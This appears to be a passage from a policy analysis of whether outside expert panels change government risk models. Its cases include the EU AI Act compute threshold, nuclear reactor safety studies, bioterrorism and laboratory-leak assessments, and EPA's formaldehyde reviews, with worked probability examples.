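Experts who agree that the $10^{25}$ threshold is out of date could still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with a third of the computing power, a new model trained with about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations would be as capable as an older one trained with $10^{25}$, which is a reason to lower the threshold to that level. But the legislators also defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a model trained with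 just over $10^{25}$ operations falls further behind them, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

The table shows what each proposal would do to three invented models. Model A is small but very good at hacking.

| Rule | Model A: $4 \times 10^{24}$ | Model B: $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Model C: $3 \times 10^{26}$ | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold, $10^{25}$ | Not presumed | Presumed | Presumed | |
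| Lower it to $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Presumed | Presumed | Presumed | Parameter |
| Raise it to $10^{26}$ | Not presumed | Not presumed | Presumed | Parameter |
| Keep $10^{25}$ and add a hacking test | Presumed | Presumed | Presumed | Structural |

Lowering the threshold and adding the test have the same effect on these three models, but only the lower threshold would catch a fourth model that was the same size as A and bad at hacking. Adding the test is a structural change because it adds a second criterion for identifying dangerous models, whereas moving the threshold only changes how much computing power counts as a warning sign.

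The panel can recommend any of these changes, but only the Commission can propose and adopt them, through secondary legislation called a delegated act. The Act requires the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still $10^{25}$ in the version of the Act dated 27 July.

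According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarised a report on an internal note, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. About four months before it appointed the panel, the Commission had therefore put a possible change to the number ahead of work that could have led to a structural change.

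The Commission was also getting advice on those criteria from outside researchers. Its Joint Research Centre published Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). If the Commission now gives more weight to how many people a model reaches, the idea may have come from that study and not from the panel.

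## The view that outside panels change the models

The best evidence that outside panels change risk models comes from fields much older than AI. The American nuclear regulator published its first full model of reactor accidents, a panel's criticism of it, a reply to the panel and, twelve years after the criticism, a new model. The published record is less complete for three other models, of bioterrorism, leaks from an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, and national emergencies in Britain. In all four cases, something other than the panel could also explain any change.

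### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

In the 1970s, regulators could learn little from past accidents about how often nuclear reactors would melt down, because no commercial reactor had yet done so. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978, according to Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. That many years without a meltdown rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1% per reactor per year. In a country with a hundred reactors, a 1% rate would mean about one meltdown a year, so regulators needed to know much more than they could learn from the record.

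Earlier attempts to calculate the figure had gone badly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the regulator, describes a 1957 government study that estimated the damage from a severe accident but had no method for estimating its probability. Some experts refused to give any number. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe at between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, found this absurdly optimistic and did not publish the updated study.

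Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970. The commission refused, but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it from 1972 with a team of more than 50 people. The Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, modelled two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and was the first full use of probabilistic risk assessment on reactors.

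The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows its possible consequences forward. If the first backup pump starts, the reactor stays cool. If it doesn't, the analyst considers the second pump, and so on until the accident ends or the core melts. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of all cooling water, and works backwards to everything that could have caused it.

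Fault trees join causes with "and" and "or" gates. If a failure requires both A and B, and the two are independent, its probability is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$$

If either cause is enough, the probability is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = 1 - (1 - P(A))(1 - P(B))$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the plant has two backup pumps, either of which could cool the core. If each pump fails to start one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. The core would then melt in this way once in ten million years.

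That answer depends heavily on the pumps' failing independently. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail together because workers maintained both of them incorrectly. If 5% of each pump's failures have a shared cause of this kind, the chance that both fail is

$$0.05 \times 0.01 + (0.95 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0006$$

The core would then melt about six times as often, even though each pump is as reliable as before. Adding the shared cause changes the model's structure.

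### The Lewis group's objections

By the time Rasmussen's team finished, Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC published the study in October 1975 with an enthusiastic press release. It announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying from a reactor accident.

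Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear power, thought the study overstated the certainty of its conclusions. In 1977 he asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The regulator's chairman instead offered him a technical review of the study, which gave outsiders more scope to criticise the model than Udall had asked for.

The regulator appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it, and others had not been involved. They took evidence for a year and reported in September 1978.

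Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. Lewis made nearly the same assessment in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, saying that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

The group's reasons were that the team often had too little data, couldn't properly quantify shared causes of failure, had in places invented statistical methods that were wrong, and had carried uncertainty through the calculation inconsistently. The last fault matters because the uncertainty in a result depends on whether the errors behind it are related. For example, engineers might know the frequency of the broken pipe and the failure rate of the pumps only to within a factor of ten either way. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty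 in their product is a factor of about 26. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, perhaps because the same optimistic engineer supplied both figures, it could be as much as 100.

Other mistakes had made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. The group could not weigh these mistakes against the errors in the other direction, so it declined to offer a better estimate.

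Some objections concerned missing or neglected pathways. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total risk, but the group was unconvinced. It also pointed out that no set of trees can be mathematically complete, so analysts can only try to show that what they left out is small.

The group still thought the method was sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to prove that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown.

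The members also complained that they could barely follow the calculations. They called the study "inscrutable" and thought this had severely hampered earlier reviews. These experts had a year and the regulator's full cooperation, and the model was published, but they still found it hard to check. A panel that sees a secret model over a few meetings is unlikely to do better.

### The regulator's first response

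Four months later, on 18 January 1979, the regulator issued a policy statement accepting the group's findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, as the group had recommended.

The regulator had therefore changed a parameter. It produced no new number but in effect accepted a wider range. Other parts of the response were procedural. The commissioners promised better peer review, and Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told officials to send the group's criticism to everyone known to have received the original study.

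Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the regulator's staff (not the physicist Lewis who led the review), circulated the policy statement with a survey of how officials had used the study. They had often mentioned it but seldom relied on it in licensing, and only three uses needed reconsideration. In one of them, officials had used the study's overall meltdown estimate as a benchmark when proposing a safety target for accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down. If the estimate was unreliable, the target was too, so the panel's objection also applied to a threshold it may never have examined.

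### The model of 1990

The regulator's next major model, NUREG-1150, covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. It appeared as a draft in February 1987 and in final form in December 1990, a little over twelve years after the Lewis group's report.

Its analysts treated the frequency of core damage as a range of possible values, each with a probability. Rasmussen's team had also published error bands, but the new analysts produced theirs much more systematically. They asked panels of experts for ranges on disputed physical questions, then ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. Reviewers quoted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered this disciplined use of expert opinion "an important advance over previous methods".

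The results were much harder to summarize. In *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report that compares the plants, the middle 90% of each range spans a factor of between ten and a hundred. The Grand Gulf plant had a median of about one core-damage accident in a million years, but the top of its range was above one in 100,000 years. *Perspectives and Uses* also advises against comparing a single best guess with a safety limit, because a plant whose median falls exactly on the limit has a 50% chance of exceeding it.

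They also warned readers to be cautious about any frequency below one in 100,000 a year, because the model might have left out some kinds of accident. The Lewis group had made the same point about completeness in 1978. For Surry and Peach Bottom, the analysts also estimated the risk from fires and earthquakes, with two competing sets of figures for earthquakes. The Lewis group had thought Rasmussen's team was wrong to dismiss either risk.

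The new estimates for Surry and Peach Bottom were lower than the old ones, partly for reasons unrelated to modelling. Surry's owners had made the plant safer by connecting several of the safety systems on its two reactors, so that one reactor could draw cooling water from the other. The analysts had also learned that the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps could fail and cause a leak, and adding this to the model increased their estimate of how often small leaks occur tenfold. This raised the estimated risk, but by less than the plant change lowered it.

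In the new model, the most important new pathway made Surry look more dangerous, although the total made it look safer.

The seal failures fit poorly with the view that panels find missing causes, because the regulator credits their discovery to years of operating plants and analysing risk. The Lewis group had warned that accident sequences might be missing from the study, but it does not seem to have named this one. Robert Budnitz, a member of the group, told an audience at the regulator in 2015 that Rasmussen's team had missed no important sequences after all. That seems to conflict with the regulator's account of the pump seals, though he may have counted seal failures as another cause of small leaks, which the original study did include.

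### Three Mile Island and other explanations

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the regulator's policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The instruments wrongly indicated that the valve was closed, and the operators shut off pumps they needed. The backup pumps had failed at the start because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure.

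The accident could explain much of what the regulator did afterwards. It gave the public and the nuclear industry strong reason to worry about small leaks and human error, and Bartel says it motivated later research on how operators make mistakes. He also dates most of the studies meant to fix WASH-1400 to the first two months or so after the policy statement, when the effects of the accident and the panel are almost impossible to separate.

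But the accident cannot explain the policy statement, which came first. It is also a poor explanation for the treatment of uncertainty. Analysts can learn from a meltdown that a pathway is real and that meltdowns may be more common than people thought, but not how to combine the uncertainty in hundreds of different failure rates, which was one of the Lewis group's main complaints.

Rasmussen's team had already identified small leaks as important. In 1978 the Lewis group complained that neither the regulator's research nor its rules adequately reflected this finding. The group was asking officials to act on the existing model. Half a year later, a small leak destroyed a reactor core after operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. The original study had not included that particular sequence.

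There are other rival explanations besides Three Mile Island. Saul Levine, who had helped run the original study and became the regulator's head of research, was already trying to start work on the study's weaknesses by 1976, the year before the Lewis group was formed. Fires had also become a priority after the Browns Ferry fire. And according to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, had covered essentially the same issues as the Lewis group in greater detail. EPRI disagreed with the group about the study's overall estimate. It thought the estimate was probably too pessimistic, and could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

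If industry reviewers had already made most of the points, the Lewis group may have mattered mainly because the regulator could not ignore it. The group had the backing of Congress and included both critics and defenders of the study. This weakens the claim that panels change models by supplying new knowledge, but panels can still change models by making officials deal with objections they had set aside.

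The group's members also brought their views to the regulator. Budnitz joined as deputy director of research in August 1978, just before the group reported, and later ran the office. Herbert Kouts, another member, chaired a committee that reviewed NUREG-1150 in 1989. If Budnitz pushed for better treatment of uncertainty while he was there, the change came partly from a panel member, but one who by then worked for the regulator and had a budget.

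Later reviewers changed the analysis more visibly than the Lewis group did. The first draft of NUREG-1150 received extensive criticism in 1987, including a review of how its analysts had estimated uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1991) states that "the underlying technical analyses" changed substantially as a result. No American reactor melted down between the first draft and the second, published in June 1989, so a new meltdown there does not explain the changes. Two further groups reviewed the second draft and recommended publication without any major reanalysis. The 1991 report includes appendices that address reviewers' comments on both drafts.

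The regulator had a draft model, outsiders criticised it, and the next draft contained a different analysis. This sequence is better evidence of influence than the link between the Lewis group and the final report, which came twelve years later. New research on severe accidents probably contributed too, but the regulator itself credited the reviewers, and it had little reason to exaggerate the faults they had found.

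### Attackers who choose

A panel objected to the basic structure of an American model of bioterrorism because terrorists, unlike failing pumps in a reactor, may well look for the weakest part of a country's defences.

The Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006 and published its report that October, according to the National Research Council, which organised expert reviews for the US government. The assessment was meant to guide biodefence spending, and a presidential directive required a new one every two years. The department asked the council to review this first assessment.

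In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the department's results, and probability models far more detailed than the data could support. Its most important objection was that the department had failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. The report includes several alternative ways of modelling terrorists' behaviour, collected from outside experts.

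For example, suppose attackers can use one of three diseases. An attack with disease A would kill 1,000 people, one with B 800, and one with C 200. Analysts estimate from past plots that attackers will use A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%. A vaccine against A or B would reduce deaths from that disease to 100.

If attackers behave like failing pumps, the probabilities stay fixed whatever the government does. The expected number of deaths from an attack, given a defence $d$, is the average over the diseases:

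$$L(d) = \sum_i p_i \, x_i(d)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that attackers use disease $i$, and $x_i(d)$ is the number of people it would kill. Now suppose that the attackers know which vaccines the government has bought and always choose the disease that would kill the most people. The average becomes a maximum:

$$L(d) = \max_i \, x_i(d)$$

| Vaccines bought | Expected deaths if the probabilities are fixed | Deaths if attackers choose the worst disease |
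|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 1,000 |
| A only | 530 | 800 |
| B only | 380 | 1,000 |
| A and B | 110 | 200 |

A government that can afford only one vaccine would buy the one against B under the first model and the one against A under the second. Under the second model, vaccinating only against B is useless because the attackers would use A anyway. This is a structural change, because the new model adds a causal link from the government's defences to the attackers' choice, and it reverses the decision without any adjustment to the death tolls.

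The second model also has problems. Real attackers may not know which vaccines are in stock, may not want to kill as many people as possible, and may not be able to make disease A. A government that always plans for a perfectly informed attacker could spend a lot of money defending against attacks that nobody can carry out. A more realistic model might let the probabilities shift partly towards undefended diseases, but analysts would have to estimate the size of that shift with little data.

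The same objection applies to models of AI misuse that treat the number of attackers and their methods as fixed. If one company makes its AI system refuse to help with cyberattacks, some attackers will give up and others will switch to a different company's system. A model that leaves out switching will overestimate how much the safeguard reduces misuse.

It is much less clear what the Department of Homeland Security did with the advice. The department received a draft in January 2008 for a security review and wrote a technical response before the final version came out on 26 September (Department of Homeland Security, 2008). Its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* promised to incorporate "all credible, substantiated" input from the council, though the department would presumably decide for itself which recommendations met that description.

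The panel objected almost two years after the department published its assessment, when the next biennial assessment was already due. If later versions allowed attackers to choose, the panel would be an obvious explanation, but the department had to produce new versions anyway and could have fixed obvious faults on its own. The department's promise isn't evidence that it changed the structure of the model. The case is a very good example of the kind of objection outsiders can make, but it is only weak evidence that governments act on such objections.

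### The Kansas laboratory

The department had to satisfy Congress as well as a panel with its other model. It planned to build the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease. That disease spreads very easily among cattle, and an outbreak could be disastrous in a state with so many of them.

Congress ordered the department to assess the site's risks, told the National Research Council to evaluate the assessment, and barred the department from committing construction money until the council finished. In 2010, the council found serious shortcomings in the first version. Congress then ordered a revision and a second review, and blocked the construction money again, as the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) explains.

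The department replaced its model in only about two years, and the revised assessment appeared in 2012. The new model used a quantitative framework, which the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Risk Approach and Calculations* (2012) called "an important advance". The analysts began by estimating the likelihood of each accident that could release foot-and-mouth virus. This step supplied four critical inputs for the rest of the calculation, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012). The structure resembles that of the reactor models, with a laboratory leak in place of a core meltdown.

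The estimated risk also seems to have fallen enormously. The figures usually quoted are a chance of about 70% that the virus would escape at some point in 50 years, from the 2010 review, and 0.11% for the same period in the 2012 revision. They are best read as orders of magnitude. If the chance is the same every year, a probability $P$ over 50 years corresponds to an annual probability of

$$p = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/50}$$

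The annual chance of an escape therefore fell from about 2.4% to about 0.0022%, or from one escape in roughly 40 years to one in roughly 45,000, a reduction by a factor of more than 1,000. The 50-year figures differ by a factor of only about 640 because a probability cannot go above 100%.

A fall of this size could come from a safer building, a different model, or both, and the two published figures don't show which. To separate the effects, analysts would need to run the old model on the new building. If this gave an annual chance of a leak of 0.24%, the new design would have made leaks ten times rarer, and changes in the model would account for the remaining factor of about 110. If it gave 0.0022%, the model changes would have made no difference to the result.

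Nuclear analysts faced the same problem at Surry and explained which changes came from the plant and which from the model. Without a similar account, the fall in the Kansas estimate shows very little about the panel's influence on the model, even though it is the most dramatic number in these cases.

In the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012), the 2012 panel called the revision "a substantial improvement" and commended the department for the effort, but did not endorse the new figure. The revision still had deficiencies and did not adequately characterise the risks of operating the laboratory, according to Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012).

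The panel worried that the department had postponed three critical areas of planning until construction had begun and the laboratory was closer to opening. In a passage published by the National Academies, the council's parent organisation, the panel warned that some risks might therefore never have entered the model. If so, the 0.11% chance of a leak covers only the pathways the department considered, and the total chance is higher. The assessment also intentionally excluded terrorism and other deliberate releases.

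The panel received the better model it had asked for but didn't trust the resulting estimate. The case is stronger evidence that outside review influenced the model's structure, because the department adopted a new framework after the first review found fault with the old one. It also shows that a government can accept much of a panel's advice and still produce an estimate that the panel's successors reject.

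The main rival explanation is that the department revised the assessment because Congress demanded it and withheld the money. The department might well have done much less if it had been free to start building. But Congress told the department to fix the shortcomings that the panel had identified in the 2010 assessment. The Kansas case therefore suggests that the panel supplied much of the content of the revision, although the pressure to make it came from Congress.

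### Britain's national risk assessment

The British government's National Security Risk Assessment covers a much wider range of dangers, from floods and pandemics to terrorist attacks. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed its method in 2021, and the government later changed the scenarios, time horizon and scoring. The full assessment is classified, so outsiders can see these changes mainly through a shorter public version, the National Risk Register. This case is therefore the weakest evidence of the four.

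Changes to scenarios are the most likely to be structural. For example, a government that had assessed only power failures caused by storms might add cyberattacks as a cause. Changes to scoring can be of any kind, depending on whether the government moves the boundary between two scores, counts a new type of harm or only redraws the chart.

A longer time horizon can raise an estimate without changing anyone's beliefs. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 2.0% chance of happening within two years and a 4.9% chance within five. If the assessment gives a higher likelihood score to anything above 4%, the flood will move up the ranking even though its annual chance hasn't changed. A longer horizon matters more for growing dangers. A two-year assessment could reasonably leave out a technology that will take four years to become dangerous, but a five-year assessment would have to include a pathway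 for it.

The Covid-19 pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation for the revision. By 2021 it had severely tested the government's planning, and the government would probably have revised its method even without the engineers. The academy could still have determined what the revision contained, but showing this would require comparing its recommendations with a draft the government wrote before receiving them.

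## The view that outside panels mainly change procedure and lend authority

A panel can be useful to a government without changing any of its estimates. A regulator that wants to restrict a chemical, for example, expects manufacturers to attack its science and can defend itself better if independent experts have reviewed the work. Some scholars think this explains much of what governments do with expert advice. Their view fits parts of a long dispute over formaldehyde, which manufacturers use in plywood, glues and plastics. Four panels reviewed the US Environmental Protection Agency's work on it between 2011 and 2024, and the agency used their advice in very different ways.

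### Jasanoff and Boswell on expert advice

Sheila Jasanoff, in *The Fifth Branch*, treats science advisers as a kind of policymaker. In an earlier article, *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987), she described how opponents of a proposed rule expose weaknesses in the science behind it. The regulator then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case, because people will not accept the rule as legitimate without one.

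Jasanoff argues in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that advisers and officials draw the line between science and policy as they work. For example, a government must decide how much evidence from rats it needs before it treats a chemical as a cause of cancer in people. The answer depends partly on biology and partly on how cautious the government wants to be. If a panel declares the government's answer scientifically acceptable, opponents will find it harder to dismiss as politics.

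Jasanoff (2020) says in *Judgment Under Siege* that risk assessments of this kind typically have no single correct outcome. If so, a panel cannot supply the right answer that the government's staff have missed. A panel can still affect the content of a model, since a negotiation over acceptable evidence may well end with a different estimate. But on Jasanoff's account, another panel of equally good scientists could have negotiated a different estimate.

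Christina Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* focuses more on what organisations want from experts. In a related article, *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008), she argues that an organisation may use knowledge to make better decisions (instrumental use), to show that it deserves its powers and budget (legitimising use), or to support a policy it already prefers (substantiating use).

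Boswell expects organisations to favour the instrumental use of knowledge if people judge them by their results, and the legitimising use if people judge them by their statements and decisions. An AI safety institute is probably closer to the second type, because the public can rarely tell whether it has prevented a disaster. Either type may also use knowledge to support its existing policy when that policy is controversial and everyone accepts that evidence should settle the argument.

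Her predictions concern organisations in general, but they are easy to apply to a risk model:

| Why the agency consults a panel | What should happen to the risk model | What the agency should do with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| To decide | It changes where the panel finds errors, even when this is inconvenient | Study the details, with no special interest in publicity |
| To gain authority | The estimates stay much the same, while procedures move towards what outsiders expect | Tell everyone that it consulted experts |
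| To support a position | It changes when the agency's preference changes | Quote the helpful parts |

Boswell tested her ideas on the European Commission's immigration department, which she chose because it seemed especially likely to use knowledge symbolically. The case therefore shows that such uses exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. Publicity is also weaker evidence of symbolic use at an American regulator than at the Commission's department, because the rules for chemical risk evaluations require peer review and the agency must explain its decisions publicly whatever its motives.

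### The formaldehyde draft of 2010

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses the health effects of chemicals through a programme called the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). For a chemical that people inhale, the programme tries to produce two numbers. The reference concentration is the amount that people could breathe continuously for life without an appreciable risk of harm other than cancer. The unit risk is the extra chance of cancer from a lifetime of breathing one unit of the chemical, usually one microgram per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). At low concentrations, analysts multiply:

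$$\text{extra lifetime risk} \approx \text{unit risk} \times \text{concentration}$$

According to the National Research Council, EPA proposed a unit risk for formaldehyde of $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ per µg/m³ in 1989, based on tumours in male rats. By that estimate, someone who breathed 10 µg/m³ for life would have an extra cancer risk of about 13 in 100,000.

The agency released a draft replacement in June 2010. The draft used records of American workers to calculate unit risks for leukaemia, Hodgkin lymphoma and nasopharyngeal cancer, which affects the upper throat behind the nose. EPA asked the National Research Council to review the draft, but the council's committee did not do its own assessment or recommend alternative values.

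The committee still commented extensively on the structure of the model. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Draft IRIS Assessment of Formaldehyde* (2011), it agreed that formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose, nasal cavity and nasopharynx, but found the evidence insufficient for the rest of the airways. It also objected to EPA's decision to group all cancers of the blood and lymph system, because they start in different cells and have different causes.

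Leukaemia was the hardest case because inhaled formaldehyde reacts almost entirely in the lining of the airways, so it is unlikely to reach the bone marrow, where leukaemia begins. EPA had suggested how formaldehyde might still cause the disease, but the committee found no experimental evidence for these explanations, so in risk-modelling terms the draft's pathway from exposure to leukaemia was missing a step.

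Yet the committee called EPA's decision to calculate unit risks for all three cancers "defensible" under the agency's own guidelines. The National Research Council acknowledged that some of these calculations were for effects that formaldehyde might not cause. A strict believer in the second view could point out that the committee doubted two of the pathways but still accepted, on procedural grounds, that EPA could estimate risks for them.

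The committee's general recommendations were mostly about method and presentation. EPA's draft was roughly 1,000 pages long but barely explained how the agency had found, judged and chosen its studies. The committee wanted EPA to shorten the text, state its criteria, put the studies in standard tables and explain how it weighed them.

The National Research Council also wrote a "roadmap" for all future IRIS assessments. One of its examples was a lung drug review whose authors started with 3,153 articles, kept 11 and recorded why they excluded the rest. The Council said that the formaldehyde assessment should not wait for a new process.

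Congress was more interested in EPA's process than in the scientific question about bone marrow. In July 2011 the House Science Committee held a hearing on how EPA developed its assessments and whether it would adopt the recommendations (House Science Committee, 2011). Three years later, according to the National Academies, the National Research Council reviewed the whole IRIS process and set out a framework in which EPA would evaluate human, animal and mechanistic studies separately before combining them.

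### What had changed by 2024

In 2014, EPA held a workshop on the leukaemia evidence, according to its page for *IRIS Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde (Inhalation)* (EPA, 2010). It suspended the formaldehyde assessment in April 2019 and resumed it in 2021. EPA released a new draft in April 2022, the National Academies reviewed it in 2023, and EPA published the final version in August 2024.

| | Draft of 2010 | Advice of 2011 | Final assessment of 2024 |
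|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers of the airways | Included sites beyond the nose and nasopharynx | Evidence sufficient only for the nose, nasal cavity and nasopharynx | Nasopharyngeal and sinonasal cancer |
| Cancers of the blood and lymph system | Broad groups as well as myeloid leukaemia | Use specific diagnoses and justify each one | Myeloid leukaemia |
| Unit risk | Calculated for three cancers | Defensible, but test other models | About $1 \times 10^{-5}$ per µg/m³ for nasopharyngeal cancer |
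| Method | Little explanation of how EPA chose studies | State criteria and use standard tables | Rebuilt around systematic review |

The list of cancers had become much closer to the one the committee thought EPA could support. AIHA's *EPA Releases Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde* (2024), from an association of workplace health specialists, names only the three cancers in the table's last column. EPA had already downgraded several others in the 2022 draft. According to the National Law Review (2022), EPA described the evidence for Hodgkin lymphoma as very weak, conflicting or poor in quality, and the evidence for cancer of the larynx as inadequate.

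Dropping these cancers changed the model's structure by removing pathways, which is a problem for the view that panels change only procedure. But EPA also had more than a decade of new research to consider, and the committee had mentioned in 2011 that researchers were updating one of the main studies of workers, so EPA might have dropped some of the cancers without the committee's advice.

Myeloid leukaemia is better evidence for the second view. The panel had asked for a stronger justification, and EPA kept the cancer on its list. According to a letter from the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, the 2022 draft's unit risk for myeloid leukaemia was low-confidence, and the White House budget office doubted the finding (*Procedural Deficiencies in Developing the 2022 Draft IRIS Formaldehyde Assessment*).

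E&E News' *EPA doubles down on link between formaldehyde and cancer* gives the final unit risk for nasopharyngeal cancer as one-hundredth per milligram per cubic metre. (The article calls this a concentration, but the units are those of a unit risk.) That is only about a quarter lower than the 1989 figure. Over 35 years of review, however, EPA had moved from tumours in rats to cancers in people, so the structure of the model had changed much more than its result. Comparing only the two numbers could therefore understate what the review achieved.

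The 2023 review seems to have had less effect on the numbers. EPA kept the thresholds from the 2022 draft, according to E&E News. *EPA's Final Formaldehyde IRIS Assessment Ignores Peer Reviews and Best Available Science* (2024), a press release from the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, accused the agency of disregarding its reviewers. But the National Academies' committee had not recommended other values, so EPA could keep its numbers without defying the committee.

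Even changes to procedure can take many years. The reviewers' top-ranked request on method, reprinted in the American Chemistry Council's *Summary of NAS Tiered Recommendations*, was for EPA to make sure readers could find and follow its methods. The 2011 committee had asked for much the same thing and complained that other committees had been raising similar problems for a decade.

### The proposal of December 2025

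A different part of EPA, its chemicals office, decides whether the uses of a chemical pose an unreasonable risk under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The office used the unit risk from IRIS in its evaluation of formaldehyde. EPA's *Draft Human Health Hazard Assessment for Formaldehyde* (2024) presented the value from the IRIS draft, and the *Human Health Hazard Assessment* (2025) presented the value from the final IRIS assessment.

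Between the two versions, the office consulted its Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals. The committee met in May 2024 and reported on 2 August. It strongly criticised the IRIS values and thought the office should not use the unit risk at all. EPA replied to its reviewers in *Formaldehyde; Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (EPA, 2025), which includes a section on the use of the IRIS assessment. It still kept the values in the final evaluation, published in January 2025.

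Eleven months later, under a new administration, the office proposed to drop them. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) argued that formaldehyde causes cancer by damaging cells in the nose, which multiply to repair the damage. If so, air with too little formaldehyde to irritate people would not start this process. EPA therefore proposed to base the whole inhalation assessment on irritation, with a threshold of 0.3 parts per million (ppm), and not to calculate cancer risk separately.

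This would be a structural change. When a chemical causes cancer by reacting directly with DNA, as EPA mainly assumed of formaldehyde in 2010, analysts usually treat even a small dose as adding a little risk. If the unit risk of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ per µg/m³ still applied at the threshold of 0.3 ppm (about 370 µg/m³), someone who breathed that concentration for life would have an extra cancer risk of about 1 in 270. Under the proposed model, EPA does not expect that person to get cancer from formaldehyde.

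The office also changed the numbers in its calculation for irritation. It takes either the lowest concentration that raised concern in studies or the highest that did not, and divides it by a safety factor to allow for people more sensitive than the volunteers.

| Version | Starting concentration | Safety factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, March 2024 | 0.5 ppm | 10 | 0.05 ppm |
| Final, January 2025 | 0.5 ppm | 3 | 0.17 ppm |
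| Proposal, December 2025 | 0.3 ppm | 1 | 0.3 ppm |

The proposal's result is almost twice as high as the old one, although its lower starting concentration makes it look stricter. For workers who use formaldehyde as an oxidising or reducing agent, EPA's higher estimate of exposure is about 0.23 ppm, between the old result and the new one. Inhalation would no longer count towards the unreasonable risk from this use or from four others. Skin contact still would, and EPA has not changed its overall conclusion that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk.

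### Was the advice a reason or a justification?

EPA says it followed its advisers. The chemicals panel had suggested that EPA could use irritation as a starting point that would also protect people from cancer. It had recommended a safety factor of 1 or 3, while another panel, the Human Studies Review Board, saw no need for a safety factor. The office's earlier move from a factor of 10 to 3 is good evidence that these panels influenced the safety factor, because the final evaluation followed the chemicals panel's report within months and used a factor within the range it recommended.

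The later move from 3 to 1 is harder to credit to them. The chemicals panel considered both numbers acceptable, so its advice cannot explain why EPA preferred one in January and the other in December. The advice also cannot explain the timing of EPA's decision to drop the unit risk. EPA had the panel's criticism for five months before it published the final evaluation, and it cites no new panel report between that evaluation and the proposal.

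The agency's leadership changed in that period. EPA now says that its chemicals office relied on the IRIS values because the office's leaders directed it to do so from January 2021 to January 2025. This is the new leadership's account of its predecessors, but it implies that leaders could overrule the panel's advice. EPA also cites a May 2025 executive order on scientific standards as a reason for reexamining the values.

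EPA relied on the advice selectively. It played down the National Academies' review because that committee had not made an independent assessment, then quoted the same committee's criticism of a study behind the reference concentration. When the chemicals panel told EPA to rely on two studies of irritation, EPA concluded that it could still use two more. It also decided that the existing peer reviews were enough and did not seek a new one, although none of the panels had reviewed the new memorandum.

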